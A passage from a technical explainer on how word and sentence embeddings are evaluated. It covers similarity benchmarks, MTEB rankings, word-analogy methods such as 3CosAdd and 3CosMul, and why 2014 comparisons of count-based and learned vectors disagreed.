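Chiu and colleagues found a much worse mismatch. They trained nine sets of skip-gram vectors on the same 3.8 billion words, varying only the context window, from 1 to 30 words on either side. They tested the vectors on eight similarity benchmarks and three applications: chunking, finding names, and labelling parts of speech. Scores on six of the eight benchmarks correlated negatively with performance on all three applications. For WordSim-353, the correlations were −0.90, −0.75 and −0.88, so picking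 a set of vectors at random would have been better than picking the highest-scoring set. SimLex-999 was the main exception, with correlations of 1.00, 0.85 and 0.98.

Chiu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between similarity and association. In the sentence *Australian scientist discovers star with telescope*, a window of one word on each side of *discovers* contains only *scientist* and *star*, which show how the word functions in a sentence. A wider window adds *telescope*, which shows the word's topic. Wide windows therefore give associated words similar vectors, which a high score on WordSim-353 requires, while the three applications depend more on how words function.

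The striking correlations all come from varying window size, so they don't show that WordSim-353 would mislead someone choosing between vectors that differ in other ways. The link between narrow windows and SimLex-999 is also somewhat uncertain, because Hill and colleagues had looked for it and found nothing.

Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, used a more varied collection of 21 sets of vectors. They were promoting a measure of their own, QVEC-CCA, but they also reported how well three similarity benchmarks predicted the results of five applications:

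| Benchmark | Topic | Metaphor | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |

With 21 sets of vectors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, and none of the negative correlations does. The moderate positive correlations for topic and sentiment are more reliable. SimLex-999 no longer stands out, and it did worst of the three on parsing, so its near-perfect results in the window experiment evidently do not carry over to other comparisons.

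Different applications also work best with different vectors because, as Bakarov suggested, they need different facets. Labelling parts of speech depends mainly on word classes, whereas parsing also draws on meaning, for example to work out which noun is the object of a verb. Each program learns its own weights for the dimensions of the vectors, so it can emphasize the facet it needs. Vectors from a narrow window contain more information useful for labelling parts of speech, while vectors from a wide window contain more that helps sort texts by topic. Cosine similarity has one fixed set of weights, so a ranking of vectors based on it can match the rankings from only some of these applications at a time.

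### Finding the nearest pair instead of ordering all pairs

*Just Rank* is the largest of the older studies, with 38 sets of word vectors and 67 ways of computing sentence vectors. Sentence benchmarks work like WordSim-353, except that people rate pairs of sentences for semantic textual similarity (STS). Wang and colleagues compared the benchmark scores with accuracy on eight classification tasks, most of them about sentiment, using a logistic regression (a linear classifier) trained on the vectors. For STS-Benchmark, a popular list, the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.53.

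Wang and colleagues blame the requirement to put dissimilar pairs in order. Most applications need similar items close together and everything else reasonably far away, so the order of unrelated pairs hardly matters. They therefore propose EvalRank, which uses only the top-rated quarter of the pairs. The program takes one sentence from each pair, ranks about 25,000 sentences by their cosine similarity to it, and notes the position of the other sentence in the pair. The score is the average of 1/position, so it is 1 if the other sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The score's correlations with performance on the eight tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.87.

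EvalRank still relies on cosines and on human ratings. With the usual scoring, STR, another list of rated sentence pairs, had a correlation of −0.08 with one of the sentiment tasks. When Wang and colleagues ran EvalRank with pairs from STR alone, the correlation with the same task was 0.83. At least in this case, cosine similarity itself did not cause the poor prediction.

The choice of tasks somewhat favours EvalRank. Wang and colleagues left two tasks out of the sentence experiments because they were too much like sentence similarity. One of these tasks was in the word-vector experiments, where the MEN benchmark predicted performance on it better than EvalRank did (0.71 against 0.61).

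They also tested whitening, a linear transformation that gives the vectors the same spread in every direction. It raised the STS-Benchmark score of BERT sentence vectors from 47 to 72 but lowered accuracy on a sentiment task from 85% to 80%. A linear transformation cannot add information to a vector, so the higher similarity score comes entirely from reweighting the directions. Most of the gain was on pairs with low similarity ratings. The gain also depended on using cosine similarity, since the whitened vectors did worse than the originals when compared by straight-line distance.

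### Sentence vectors on today's leaderboards

Current embedding models produce vectors for sentences and whole passages, and developers usually compare them on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. *MTEB* was the work of Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), who wanted to know whether models that do well on STS are also good for other purposes. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto reference leaderboard. Its English part originally had 56 datasets:

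| Type of task | Datasets | How the vectors produce an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 12 | a logistic regression trained on the vectors |
| Clustering | 11 | grouping by distance (k-means) |
| Pair classification | 3 | cosine |
| Reranking | 4 | cosine |
| Retrieval | 15 | cosine |
| STS | 10 | cosine, compared with human ratings |
| Summarisation | 1 | cosine, compared with human ratings |

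The method has hardly changed. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026), a paper from November 2026, lists the same kinds of scoring.

STS predicts classification better than retrieval, even though STS and retrieval both use cosines. For the 31 models in the main results of Muennighoff and colleagues, the average STS score has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the classification score but only 0.41 with the retrieval score. Among the 21 models with an STS score above 76, the correlation with retrieval is −0.37.

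Differences in training explain much of this, as two models built on the same network, Google's T5, illustrate. ST5 learned mainly from pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other, and GTR from search queries and matching passages. These are the scores of their largest versions, next to those of an OpenAI model intended for similarity and of plain GloVe vectors:

| Model | STS | Classification | Retrieval | Average of all 56 |
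|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5-XXL | 82.6 | 73.4 | 42.2 | 59.5 |
| GTR-XXL | 78.4 | 67.4 | 48.5 | 59.0 |
| OpenAI Ada Similarity | 78.6 | 70.4 | 18.4 | 49.5 |
| GloVe | 61.9 | 57.3 | 21.6 | 42.0 |

Ada Similarity did far better than GloVe on STS but worse on retrieval. The two tasks differ in what counts as close. In STS, both texts are sentences of the same kind, and a high rating means that they mean nearly the same thing. In retrieval, the query is often a short question, and the passage that answers it is longer and contains information the question does not.

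ST5-XXL and GTR-XXL have almost identical averages, though ST5-XXL is clearly better for classification and GTR-XXL for search. This kind of average combines classifier accuracy, rank correlations and measures of search quality, so it is neither a point-based evaluation nor a task-based one. Its meaning also depends on how many datasets of each type the suite contains.

*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes two ways of averaging scores on MTEB's current English version, which has 41 datasets. One takes the mean over all datasets, and the other averages within each task type first, then across types. The choice can change which of two models ranks higher. In the 2022 scores, which cover 56 datasets, SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, a model trained for search, beats ST5-XL 58.8 to 57.9 over all datasets but loses 57.2 to 58.0 when each task type counts equally.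 Most of the change comes from retrieval, where the SGPT model is far ahead. Retrieval counts for less in the second average because it makes up 15 of the 56 datasets but only one of the seven task types.

*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. It ranks models by Borda count, which combines each model's rank on every task. This avoids averaging scores on different scales, but it still combines rankings from cosine-scored and classifier-scored tasks. Classification supplies 43 of the 132 datasets in the multilingual suite, a larger share than in the original English one. The multilingual suite's overall winner, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scores higher than GritLM-7B on STS (76.8 to 73.3) but lower on retrieval (57.1 to 58.3).

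STS scores have become very high. *TextME* (2026) reports an average of 90.4 across six STS datasets for Qwen3-Embed-4B, a recent model based on a large language model. The paper uses these scores to justify using text embeddings as a common space for other kinds of data, so researchers still treat STS as evidence of general quality.

### When the product ranks by cosine

Many search systems rank documents by cosine similarity alone, without the better method of extracting information from the vectors that critics of cosine often assume is available. The system computes and stores a vector for every document in advance. When a query arrives, it computes the query's vector and returns the documents with the highest cosines. Information that has too little weight to affect the cosine doesn't affect the results.

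For someone building such a system, the unequal weights of the facets are therefore not a flaw in the test. Even if a classifier can separate *gato* from *gata* without error, a user who searches for *gato* in the earlier example will still get *gata* first. The arbitrary scales that some kinds of training produce are not a flaw in the test either. They may not be evidence of what the model has learned, but they determine which documents the user sees, so a test that corrected for them would not measure the system being built.

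Classifier tests can mislead when a program will compare sentence vectors directly. Before MTEB, SentEval was a popular collection of tests for sentence vectors, and it focuses on training classifiers on top of them. Muennighoff and colleagues criticise it for lacking tasks such as retrieval and clustering, in which a program compares the vectors directly. For example, Ada Similarity had one of the best classification scores of the 31 models but the fourth-worst retrieval score.

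Recent evidence suggests that the arrangement of nearest neighbours matters for this kind of use. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 current models on five MTEB tasks. It measured how much the nearest neighbours of paired texts overlap, and found that this and a second geometric measure had correlations of up to 0.97 with performance. The scoring method partly explains these correlations, because MTEB uses cosine similarity to score all the types of task chosen, including retrieval. The tasks did not include classification, so the result supports judging a search model by its neighbours but does not extend to other uses.

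The defence is convincing for tests that use realistic queries and documents. It is much weaker for human similarity ratings, because STS and retrieval scores have a rank correlation of 0.41 even though both come from cosines. Someone choosing a model for search should look at its retrieval scores, preferably on documents like those they will search. RTEB, a newer benchmark, covers only retrieval, in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Similarity ratings remain the right standard for modelling how people judge similarity, and Wang and colleagues would keep them for that purpose.

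## What word-analogy questions test

An analogy question such as "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?" has one right answer, so nobody has to rate how similar *cup* and *coffee* are. Each question also concerns a single relation, here between a capital and its country, whereas a similarity rating mixes all the facets of a word. But the usual method of answering the questions also relies on full-space cosines, and much of the score comes from words simply being close together.

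### The offset method

The offset of a pair of words is the difference between their vectors, such as *England* − *London*. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues, who also developed word2vec, reported that pairs with the same relation tend to have similar offsets. If so, adding *England* − *London* to *Baghdad* should give a vector close to *Iraq*.

To answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", a program scales every word vector to length 1 and computes the target **c** + (**b** − **a**). It then returns the word in the vocabulary whose vector has the highest cosine with the target, excluding *a*, *b* and *c*. This procedure is called 3CosAdd. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected word. The best-known collection, the Google set, has 19,544 questions on 14 relations, including capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses.

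The method works perfectly on the invented Spanish vectors from earlier. *Gata* differs from *gato* only in its gender part, so *perro* + (*gata* − *gato*) equals the vector for *perra* (female dog). This target vector has a cosine of 1 with *perra* and 0.857 with *perro*, so the program would find *perra* even without discarding the question words.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that one can rewrite the method without any offsets. For a candidate **x** of length 1,

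$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{|\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}|}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins. Since all the vectors have length 1, the dot products are cosines, and 3CosAdd picks the word that maximises

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{c})+\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b})-\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})$$

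The word chosen as the answer is similar to *c* and *b* and dissimilar to *a*. Each similarity is an ordinary cosine over all dimensions, with the same unequal weights on facets as in a similarity benchmark.

### Why Mosul beats Iraq

The answer to the Baghdad question should be similar to *England*, because both are countries, and to *Baghdad*, because both belong to the same region. Levy and Goldberg give these cosines for PPMI vectors computed from Wikipedia:

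| Candidate | Cosine with *England* | with *Baghdad* | with *London* | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

3CosAdd returns *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. In relative terms, *Iraq* is much more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, but the absolute difference is only 0.018, while *Mosul* is more similar to *Baghdad* by 0.038. The shared region therefore outweighs being a country, even though the question is about countries.

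Levy and Goldberg proposed to multiply and divide the cosines instead of adding and subtracting them. Their formula, 3CosMul, is

$$\frac{\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{c})\,\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b})}{\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})+0.001}$$

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Now only ratios matter. The cosine of *Iraq* with *England* is 1.58 times that of *Mosul*. *Mosul* has an advantage of 1.18 times on *Baghdad* and 1.22 times on *London*, which together make 1.44, so *Iraq* wins.

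With learned vectors, 3CosAdd also returns *Mosul*, and in Levy and Goldberg's example 3CosMul again corrects the answer, by 0.736 to 0.691. Those scores use the raw cosines. Learned vectors can have negative cosines, which would break the formula, so Levy and Goldberg converted each cosine to (1 + cos)/2 for their experiments. After this conversion *Mosul* leads again, by 0.868 to 0.831, because the cosines with *England* rise from 0.130 and 0.153 to 0.565 and 0.577, which brings their ratio close to 1. The correction is therefore weaker for learned vectors than the example suggests. 3CosMul still raised the accuracy of learned vectors on the Google set from 62.7% to 66.7%, and it helped count-based vectors far more.

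The remaining mistakes also show the unequal weights. On questions about verb forms, answers with the right verb in the wrong form were more than ten times as common as answers with the right form of the wrong verb. Some wrong answers also recurred across many questions. With learned vectors, *Fresno* was the wrong answer to 82 questions about cities and states, and wrong answers that recurred at least ten times within a relation made up 39% of all errors.

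Levy and Goldberg tested a direct comparison of offsets, choosing the word *x* for which **x** − **c** has the highest cosine with **b** − **a**. On the Google set with learned vectors, accuracy fell from 62.7% with 3CosAdd to 14.5%. For "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?", this method tends to find feminine words unrelated to royalty, because it ignores how far the answer is from *king*. On another dataset, where the program only had to rank word pairs that were already related, comparing offsets did better than 3CosAdd (44.8% against 38.5%). The offsets do contain information about the relation, but when the program has to search a full vocabulary, 3CosAdd succeeds mostly because it favors words close to *c*.

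### Getting the answer without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how many questions a program can answer while ignoring part of them. The simplest baseline ignores *a* and *b* and returns the nearest neighbour of *c*. With one set of skip-gram vectors, its accuracy on plurals was 0.70, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Another baseline subtracts the offset instead of adding it, which moves the target in the wrong direction, but it still reached 0.45 on plurals.

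In the Spanish example, suppose that *gata* differed from *gato* only in a direction in which every other word has a value of zero. The offset would then contain no information about gender in other words, and the target would be *perro* plus an irrelevant component. Its nearest neighbour would be *perro*, which the program discards, and the next nearest would be *perra*, so the test would record a correct answer.

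Discarding the question words greatly changes the results with real vectors. When Linzen left them in, the program returned *c* in 93% of cases and *b* in another 5%. As Linzen acknowledges, a person would also rule out the question words, so the rule is sensible for solving analogies. It is harder to defend if the aim is to show that adding the offset leads to the right place, because the target is usually still closest to *c*.

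Linzen also reversed the questions, and accuracy on US cities fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Reversing a question would make no difference if all the offsets from cities to states were the same, because the offsets from states to cities would then be the same too. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which accepts only one answer even when a question has many reasonable ones, such as "*Illinois* is to *Chicago* as *California* is to what?" But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 0.90 to 0.53, although each country has only one capital. Across the 14 relations, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes for the nearest-neighbour baseline, which doesn't use the offset.

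These baselines can change which vectors look best. Linzen compared three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed in their context windows:

| Window on each side | 3CosAdd | Gain over ignoring *a* | Gain over ignoring *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The vectors with the lowest total gained most over the baselines, and Linzen concludes that they provide the most evidence of consistent offsets. This is a reasonable reading, but subtracting the baseline score favours vectors with weak baselines, because they have more room to improve. If 3CosAdd also solves every question the baselines solve, then it solves 47%, 47% and 44% of the questions that the nearest neighbour of *c* gets wrong for the three sets, which are nearly equal shares. For the baseline that ignores only *a*, the shares are 47%,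 42% and 38%, so the narrow-window vectors still gain most. In both comparisons, the higher totals of the other two sets come from the closeness of the word vectors.

The totals also don't show differences between relations. The narrow window did much better than the widest on verb forms such as *decrease* and *decreases* (0.70 against 0.44), while the wide window did much better on US cities (0.68 against 0.42). This matches what Chiu and colleagues found about windows. How the two windows compare overall depends on how many questions of each type the set happens to contain. The Google set has 4,524 questions on its longer list of capitals but only 506 on gender.

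Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) argue against using analogies as a benchmark in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*. They found that two more elaborate methods that score higher than 3CosAdd also depend on how similar the words are.

### The regularity that survives

A flawed test does not prove that the offsets are inconsistent. To measure them separately, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score of the correct answer *d* into parts. Apart from the division by lengths, the score is

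$$(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})\cdot\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{d}+(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})\cdot(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{c})+(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

The first term is the similarity of *c* and *d*, which the nearest-neighbour baseline exploits. The second compares the two offsets, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third does not depend on *d*. For word2vec vectors trained on news, the first term was large compared with the other two. The offset term was always positive but usually small.

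The same algebra explains why the program returns *c* so often. For vectors of length 1, *d* scores higher than *c* only if the offset term exceeds 1 − cos(**c**,**d**). The squared length of **d** − **c** is 2(1 − cos(**c**,**d**)). If the two offsets are equally long, the offset term is this squared length times the cosine of the angle between them, so *d* scores higher only if that cosine is above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets have similar lengths, but their average cosines are well below 0.5.

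A positive average cosine is not enough to establish a relation, however. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, then *Paris* − *France* and *Beijing* − *China* point roughly the same way, but so do *Beijing* − *France* and *Paris* − *China*. The vectors would separate capitals from countries without recording which capital belongs to which country. Fournier and colleagues therefore re-paired the words of each relation at random. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets have a higher cosine than two re-paired ones, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. They used BATS, a collection of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each:

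| Type of relation | Mean cosine of true offsets | Mean cosine after re-pairing | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation, such as adding *un-* | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopaedic, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic, such as synonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The offsets between paired words show a real regularity for inflection and a moderate one for word formation. For encyclopaedic relations, most of the apparent agreement between offsets remains when the words are randomly re-paired, so it comes mainly from the two sets of words occupying separate regions of the space. In a follow-up paper, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) describe the offsets as closer to orthogonal than to parallel, though more parallel than expected by chance.

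The new score ranks vectors differently from the standard test. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built from text and a database of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency of six sets on all four types of relation. On inflection it scored 0.924, against 0.851 for word2vec, but its accuracy on the standard inflection questions was 0.360, against 0.686 for word2vec.

Closeness between words still partly affects pairing consistency. The offset *Beijing* − *France* contains all the differences between France and China, so what the true offsets share makes up a smaller part of it. Pairs of very similar words therefore tend to get higher scores, as Fournier and colleagues observed. The cosine between offsets is also still a full-space measure. If two offsets share a component of length 1 and each has an unrelated component of length 3, their cosine is only 0.1. A score near chance is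 therefore weak evidence that the vectors lack the relation.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation for why offsets agree at all. It assumes that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute independently multiplies the word's chance of appearing near another word by some factor. PMI is a logarithm, so it turns the product of these factors into a sum. *King* and *queen* therefore differ by the same amounts as *man* and *woman* in every column of the PMI table, and the offsets are identical. Because the difference appears in every column, the model also explains an earlier finding that analogies survive when the co-occurrences of *king* with *queen*, *man* with *woman* and so on are removed from the data. Attributes in real text are unlikely to be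 fully independent, which may be one reason real offsets agree only weakly.

An explanation from 2019 did worse. It required *king* and *woman* together to occur in much the same contexts as *man* and *queen* together. When Fournier and Dunbar checked this in Wikipedia text, millions of other word pairs typically matched better than the correct pair.

### Analogies as tests in 2025 and 2026

Developers of word vectors still report 3CosAdd scores. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, used the Google set to check updated GloVe vectors trained on newer text. With 300 dimensions, the new vectors scored 71.8% and the 2014 vectors 71.7%. With 50 dimensions, the new vectors were slightly worse on the analogies (45.5% against 46.2%) but clearly better at finding names in 2023 news articles, where the F1 score rose from 82.1 to 84.6. Capitals and plurals have hardly changed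 since 2014, so these questions cannot show whether the vectors cover words such as *covid*, which the update was meant to add.

Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) write in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that the Google set and BATS are still the only widely used analogy benchmarks. They consider questions about word forms nearly solved and rather uninformative, because anyone can complete "*try* is to *trying* as *zoop* is to what?" without knowing what *zoop* means.

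Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, ran BATS on 13 models, including several large language models, and compared methods of answering. LRCos trains a classifier to recognise words of the right type, such as capitals, and combines its output with the cosine to *c*. These are the accuracies for some of the models:

| Model | 3CosAdd | LRCos |
|---|---|---|
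| OpenAI ADA-002 | 0.412 | 0.375 |
| Google PaLM (embedding model) | 0.398 | 0.534 |
| GloVe | 0.348 | 0.488 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.174 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3 | 0.050 | 0.053 |

ADA-002 ranks first of the 13 with 3CosAdd but sixth with LRCos. The Universal Sentence Encoder, an older Google model, scores more than twice as high with LRCos as with 3CosAdd. LRCos uses many examples of a relation instead of one, but this explains little of the gain, because averaging the offsets of many pairs raised the encoder's score only to 0.212. The encoder's vectors evidently contain information about word types that 3CosAdd does not use.

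Llama 3's poor result does not necessarily mean that its vectors lack the relations either. Mahajan and colleagues used the final layer, and Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that the choice of subspace matters greatly in a related model, Llama 2. Before doing the arithmetic, they transformed the model's vectors using the weights of components that copy the meaning of earlier words, which raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. The transformation still worked when limited to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. A different transformation, from components that copy exact spellings, worked better for questions such as "*code* is to *coding* as *dance* is to what?". These tests were stricter than usual because they left the question words among the candidates, but easier because they took candidates only from the word list for each relation.

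Psychologists have used the offset idea as a theory of human judgement. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used GloVe vectors to compare the answers that people and six language models gave to 846 analogy questions. Similarity to *c* alone predicted the full spread of answers better than the offset did, much as Linzen's baseline would suggest, but the offset was better at predicting the most common answers. When people rated how good the answers were, agreement between the offsets predicted the ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.19, or less than 4% of the variance. Offsets in the language models' own vectors were even poorer predictors, so a model can produce good analogies without obvious parallelograms in its vectors.

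Tests of today's chat models usually pose the analogy as a question in words, without using vectors. They measure how well the model reasons and cannot show how it represents the words. Models may still take shortcuts. Petersen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models seemed to solve some analogies by association with the third word, and they warn that models may have seen well-known questions during training.

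*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) uses letter sequences from a scrambled alphabet to make memorised answers less useful. If the alphabet begins *m, q, a, t, z*, for example, the rule "replace the last letter with its successor" turns *m q a* into *m q t*. The model must infer the rule from one example and apply it to new letters. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the problems with neighbouring letters and 97.3% of those with letters two places apart. GLM-5.3 fell from 58.7% to 29.5%, below the 51.5% that people scored on the harder version in an earlier study.

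## Why the tests disagreed about count-based and learned vectors

In 2014, researchers published conflicting findings on whether learned word vectors are better than count-based ones. They all relied on similarity ratings, analogy questions or both. Most of the conflict came from settings built into the word2vec software that nobody had applied to the count-based vectors. The tests also caused some of it.

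### Conflicting results from 2014

Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski made the first systematic comparison of count-based and learned vectors in *Don't count, predict!*. They were experts in the count-based kind and were annoyed by the excitement about word2vec. "Our secret wish was to discover that it is all hype," they wrote.

They computed both kinds of vectors from the same 2.8 billion words of text. The 36 count-based sets differed in window size, in weighting (PPMI or an alternative called local mutual information), and in whether and how they were compressed. The 48 learned sets all came from CBOW, with different windows, vector lengths and training options. These are the best scores of each kind on some of the tests, times 100:

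| Test | Count-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 62 | 75 |
| MEN (similarity ratings) | 72 | 80 |
| TOEFL synonyms | 76 | 91 |
| Sorting 402 concepts into 21 categories | 66 | 75 |
| Typical subjects and objects, first set | 41 | 41 |
| Typical subjects and objects, second set | 27 | 28 |
| Google analogies | 49 | 68 |

A typical TOEFL question asks which of *imposed*, *believed*, *requested* and *correlated* means the same as *levied*. The tests of subjects and objects use human ratings of how well a noun fits a verb. For example, *people* is a typical subject of *eat* but not a typical object.

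Choosing the best of dozens of sets of vectors on the test itself inflates the scores, but it did not cause the gap. When Baroni and colleagues instead chose one count-based set and one learned set by their scores on a separate list of 65 word pairs, the learned vectors still led by 71 to 59 on WordSim-353 and by 66 to 35 on the analogies.

Baroni and colleagues also tested an older set of learned vectors, which Collobert and Weston had trained for two months on Wikipedia. These vectors scored only 48 on WordSim-353 and 11 on the analogies. Baroni and colleagues remarked that they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had used this set to represent learned vectors. Training by prediction was therefore not enough to produce good scores.

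Levy and Goldberg compared skip-gram with PPMI vectors on two sets of analogy questions. Besides the Google set, they used the MSR set, which has 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?" The result depended on the formula for choosing the answer:

| Questions | Formula | Count-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3CosAdd | 45.05% | 62.70% |
| Google | 3CosMul | 68.24% | 66.72% |
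| MSR | 3CosAdd | 29.04% | 53.98% |
| MSR | 3CosMul | 56.83% | 59.09% |

With the same vectors, multiplying the cosines instead of adding them turned an 18-point deficit on the Google set into a small lead.

Although the totals were nearly equal, scores on some types of question differed widely. With 3CosMul, the count-based vectors did better on the longer list of capitals (92.7% to 77.6%), while the learned ones did better on past tenses (65.8% to 48.9%). Hubs partly explain the count-based vectors' low score on past tenses, where *who* was the wrong answer 138 times. On about a fifth of all Google questions, only one of the two sets of vectors led to the right answer.

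The third paper, *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), introduced a new method. It reported scores on the Google set of 71.7% for GloVe, 69.1% for skip-gram and 65.7% for CBOW, all trained on the same 6 billion words. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze cite this paper among those that found learned vectors better than count-based ones. But Pennington and colleagues saw no dramatic difference between the two families, and credited GloVe's success partly to its direct use of counts.

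Pennington and colleagues got mixed results for count-based vectors. The best ones, which compressed the logarithms of the counts, reached only 60.1% on the analogies, but they scored 65.7 on WordSim-353, almost the same as GloVe (65.8) and higher than skip-gram (62.8). Pennington and colleagues left PPMI out of the comparison because it did very poorly on analogies in their trials. They also wrote that it fills in the empty cells of the table and so becomes unmanageable with a large vocabulary. This second reason is puzzling, because PPMI gives every empty cell a value of zero.

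### Why skip-gram amounts to compressing a table

Skip-gram and PPMI use almost the same information, so a large difference in quality would be surprising. Levy and Goldberg proved the connection between them in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

Take one word *w* and one context *c*. Skip-gram encounters them as real neighbours *n* times, where *n* is their count in the corpus. The context *c* also turns up by chance among the *k* noise words for each real neighbour of *w*. If skip-gram draws each noise word in proportion to its frequency, this happens about *m* times, where *m* is *k* times the number of co-occurrences we would expect by chance. Writing *x* for the dot product **w**·**c**, the part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

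$$n\log\sigma(x)+m\log\sigma(-x)$$

Training tries to make this as large as possible. The derivative with respect to *x* is *n*σ(−*x*) − *m*σ(*x*), which is zero when σ(*x*) = *n*/(*n* + *m*). So the best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is simply the fraction of its appearances in which it is real. Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) = eˣ, it follows that

$$x=\log\frac{n}{m}=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

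In the table of counts from Wikipedia, *cherry* and *pie* occur together 442 times, compared with 21.2 expected by chance. With *k* = 5, they appear as a noise pair about 106 times, so the best probability that the pair is real rather than noise is 442/548, or 0.81, and the best dot product is 1.43. In natural logarithms, the PMI of the pair is 3.04 and log 5 is 1.61, and their difference is also 1.43.

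If every dot product reached its best value, the word and context vectors together would reproduce the PMI table, with each entry lowered by log *k*. Levy and Goldberg describe this as implicitly factorising the table, that is, splitting it into two sets of vectors.

The derivation assumes that training can set each dot product freely, which is impossible with short vectors. With a vocabulary of 189,533 words, the table has about 36 billion cells, but two sets of 500-dimensional vectors contain only 190 million numbers. Some dot products must therefore be wrong, and the methods distribute the errors differently. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to compress a PPMI table, minimises the squared error with all cells weighted equally. Skip-gram gives more weight to frequent pairs. It also incurs almost no loss on pairs that never occur together, although their PMI is minus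 infinity, because a dot product of −5 already gives a probability below 1%.

A better fit to skip-gram's objective does not guarantee better benchmark scores. Levy and Goldberg found that, with 500 dimensions and *k* = 5, skip-gram was 36% off the best possible value of its objective and SVD was 95% off. SVD could still do at least as well as skip-gram on similarity ratings, but it did worse on analogies.

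### Settings that came with word2vec

If the two kinds of vectors are so closely related, something else must explain the large gaps. Levy and colleagues looked for it in the many small design choices in word2vec and GloVe, some of which the original papers mention only in passing or not at all. They treated each choice as a setting and applied it to the other methods wherever possible. From the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, they produced 672 sets of vectors: 72 with PPMI, 432 with SVD, 144 with skip-gram and 24 with GloVe.

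Some settings change which co-occurrences go into the table. Word2vec gives nearby words more weight, so that in a five-word window the adjacent word counts fully and the fifth word counts one fifth. It also deletes many occurrences of very common words before training. Levy and colleagues used the published rule, which removes an occurrence with probability

$$p=1-\sqrt{t/f}$$

where *f* is the word's share of the corpus and *t* is 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.

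Context distribution smoothing changes the PMI values. Word2vec does not draw noise words exactly in proportion to their counts, but raises each count to the power 0.75 first, so rare words come up more often than they otherwise would. To get the same effect in a PMI table, Levy and colleagues replaced the probability of the context by

$$P_{0.75}(c)=\frac{\#(c)^{0.75}}{\sum_{c'}\#(c')^{0.75}}$$

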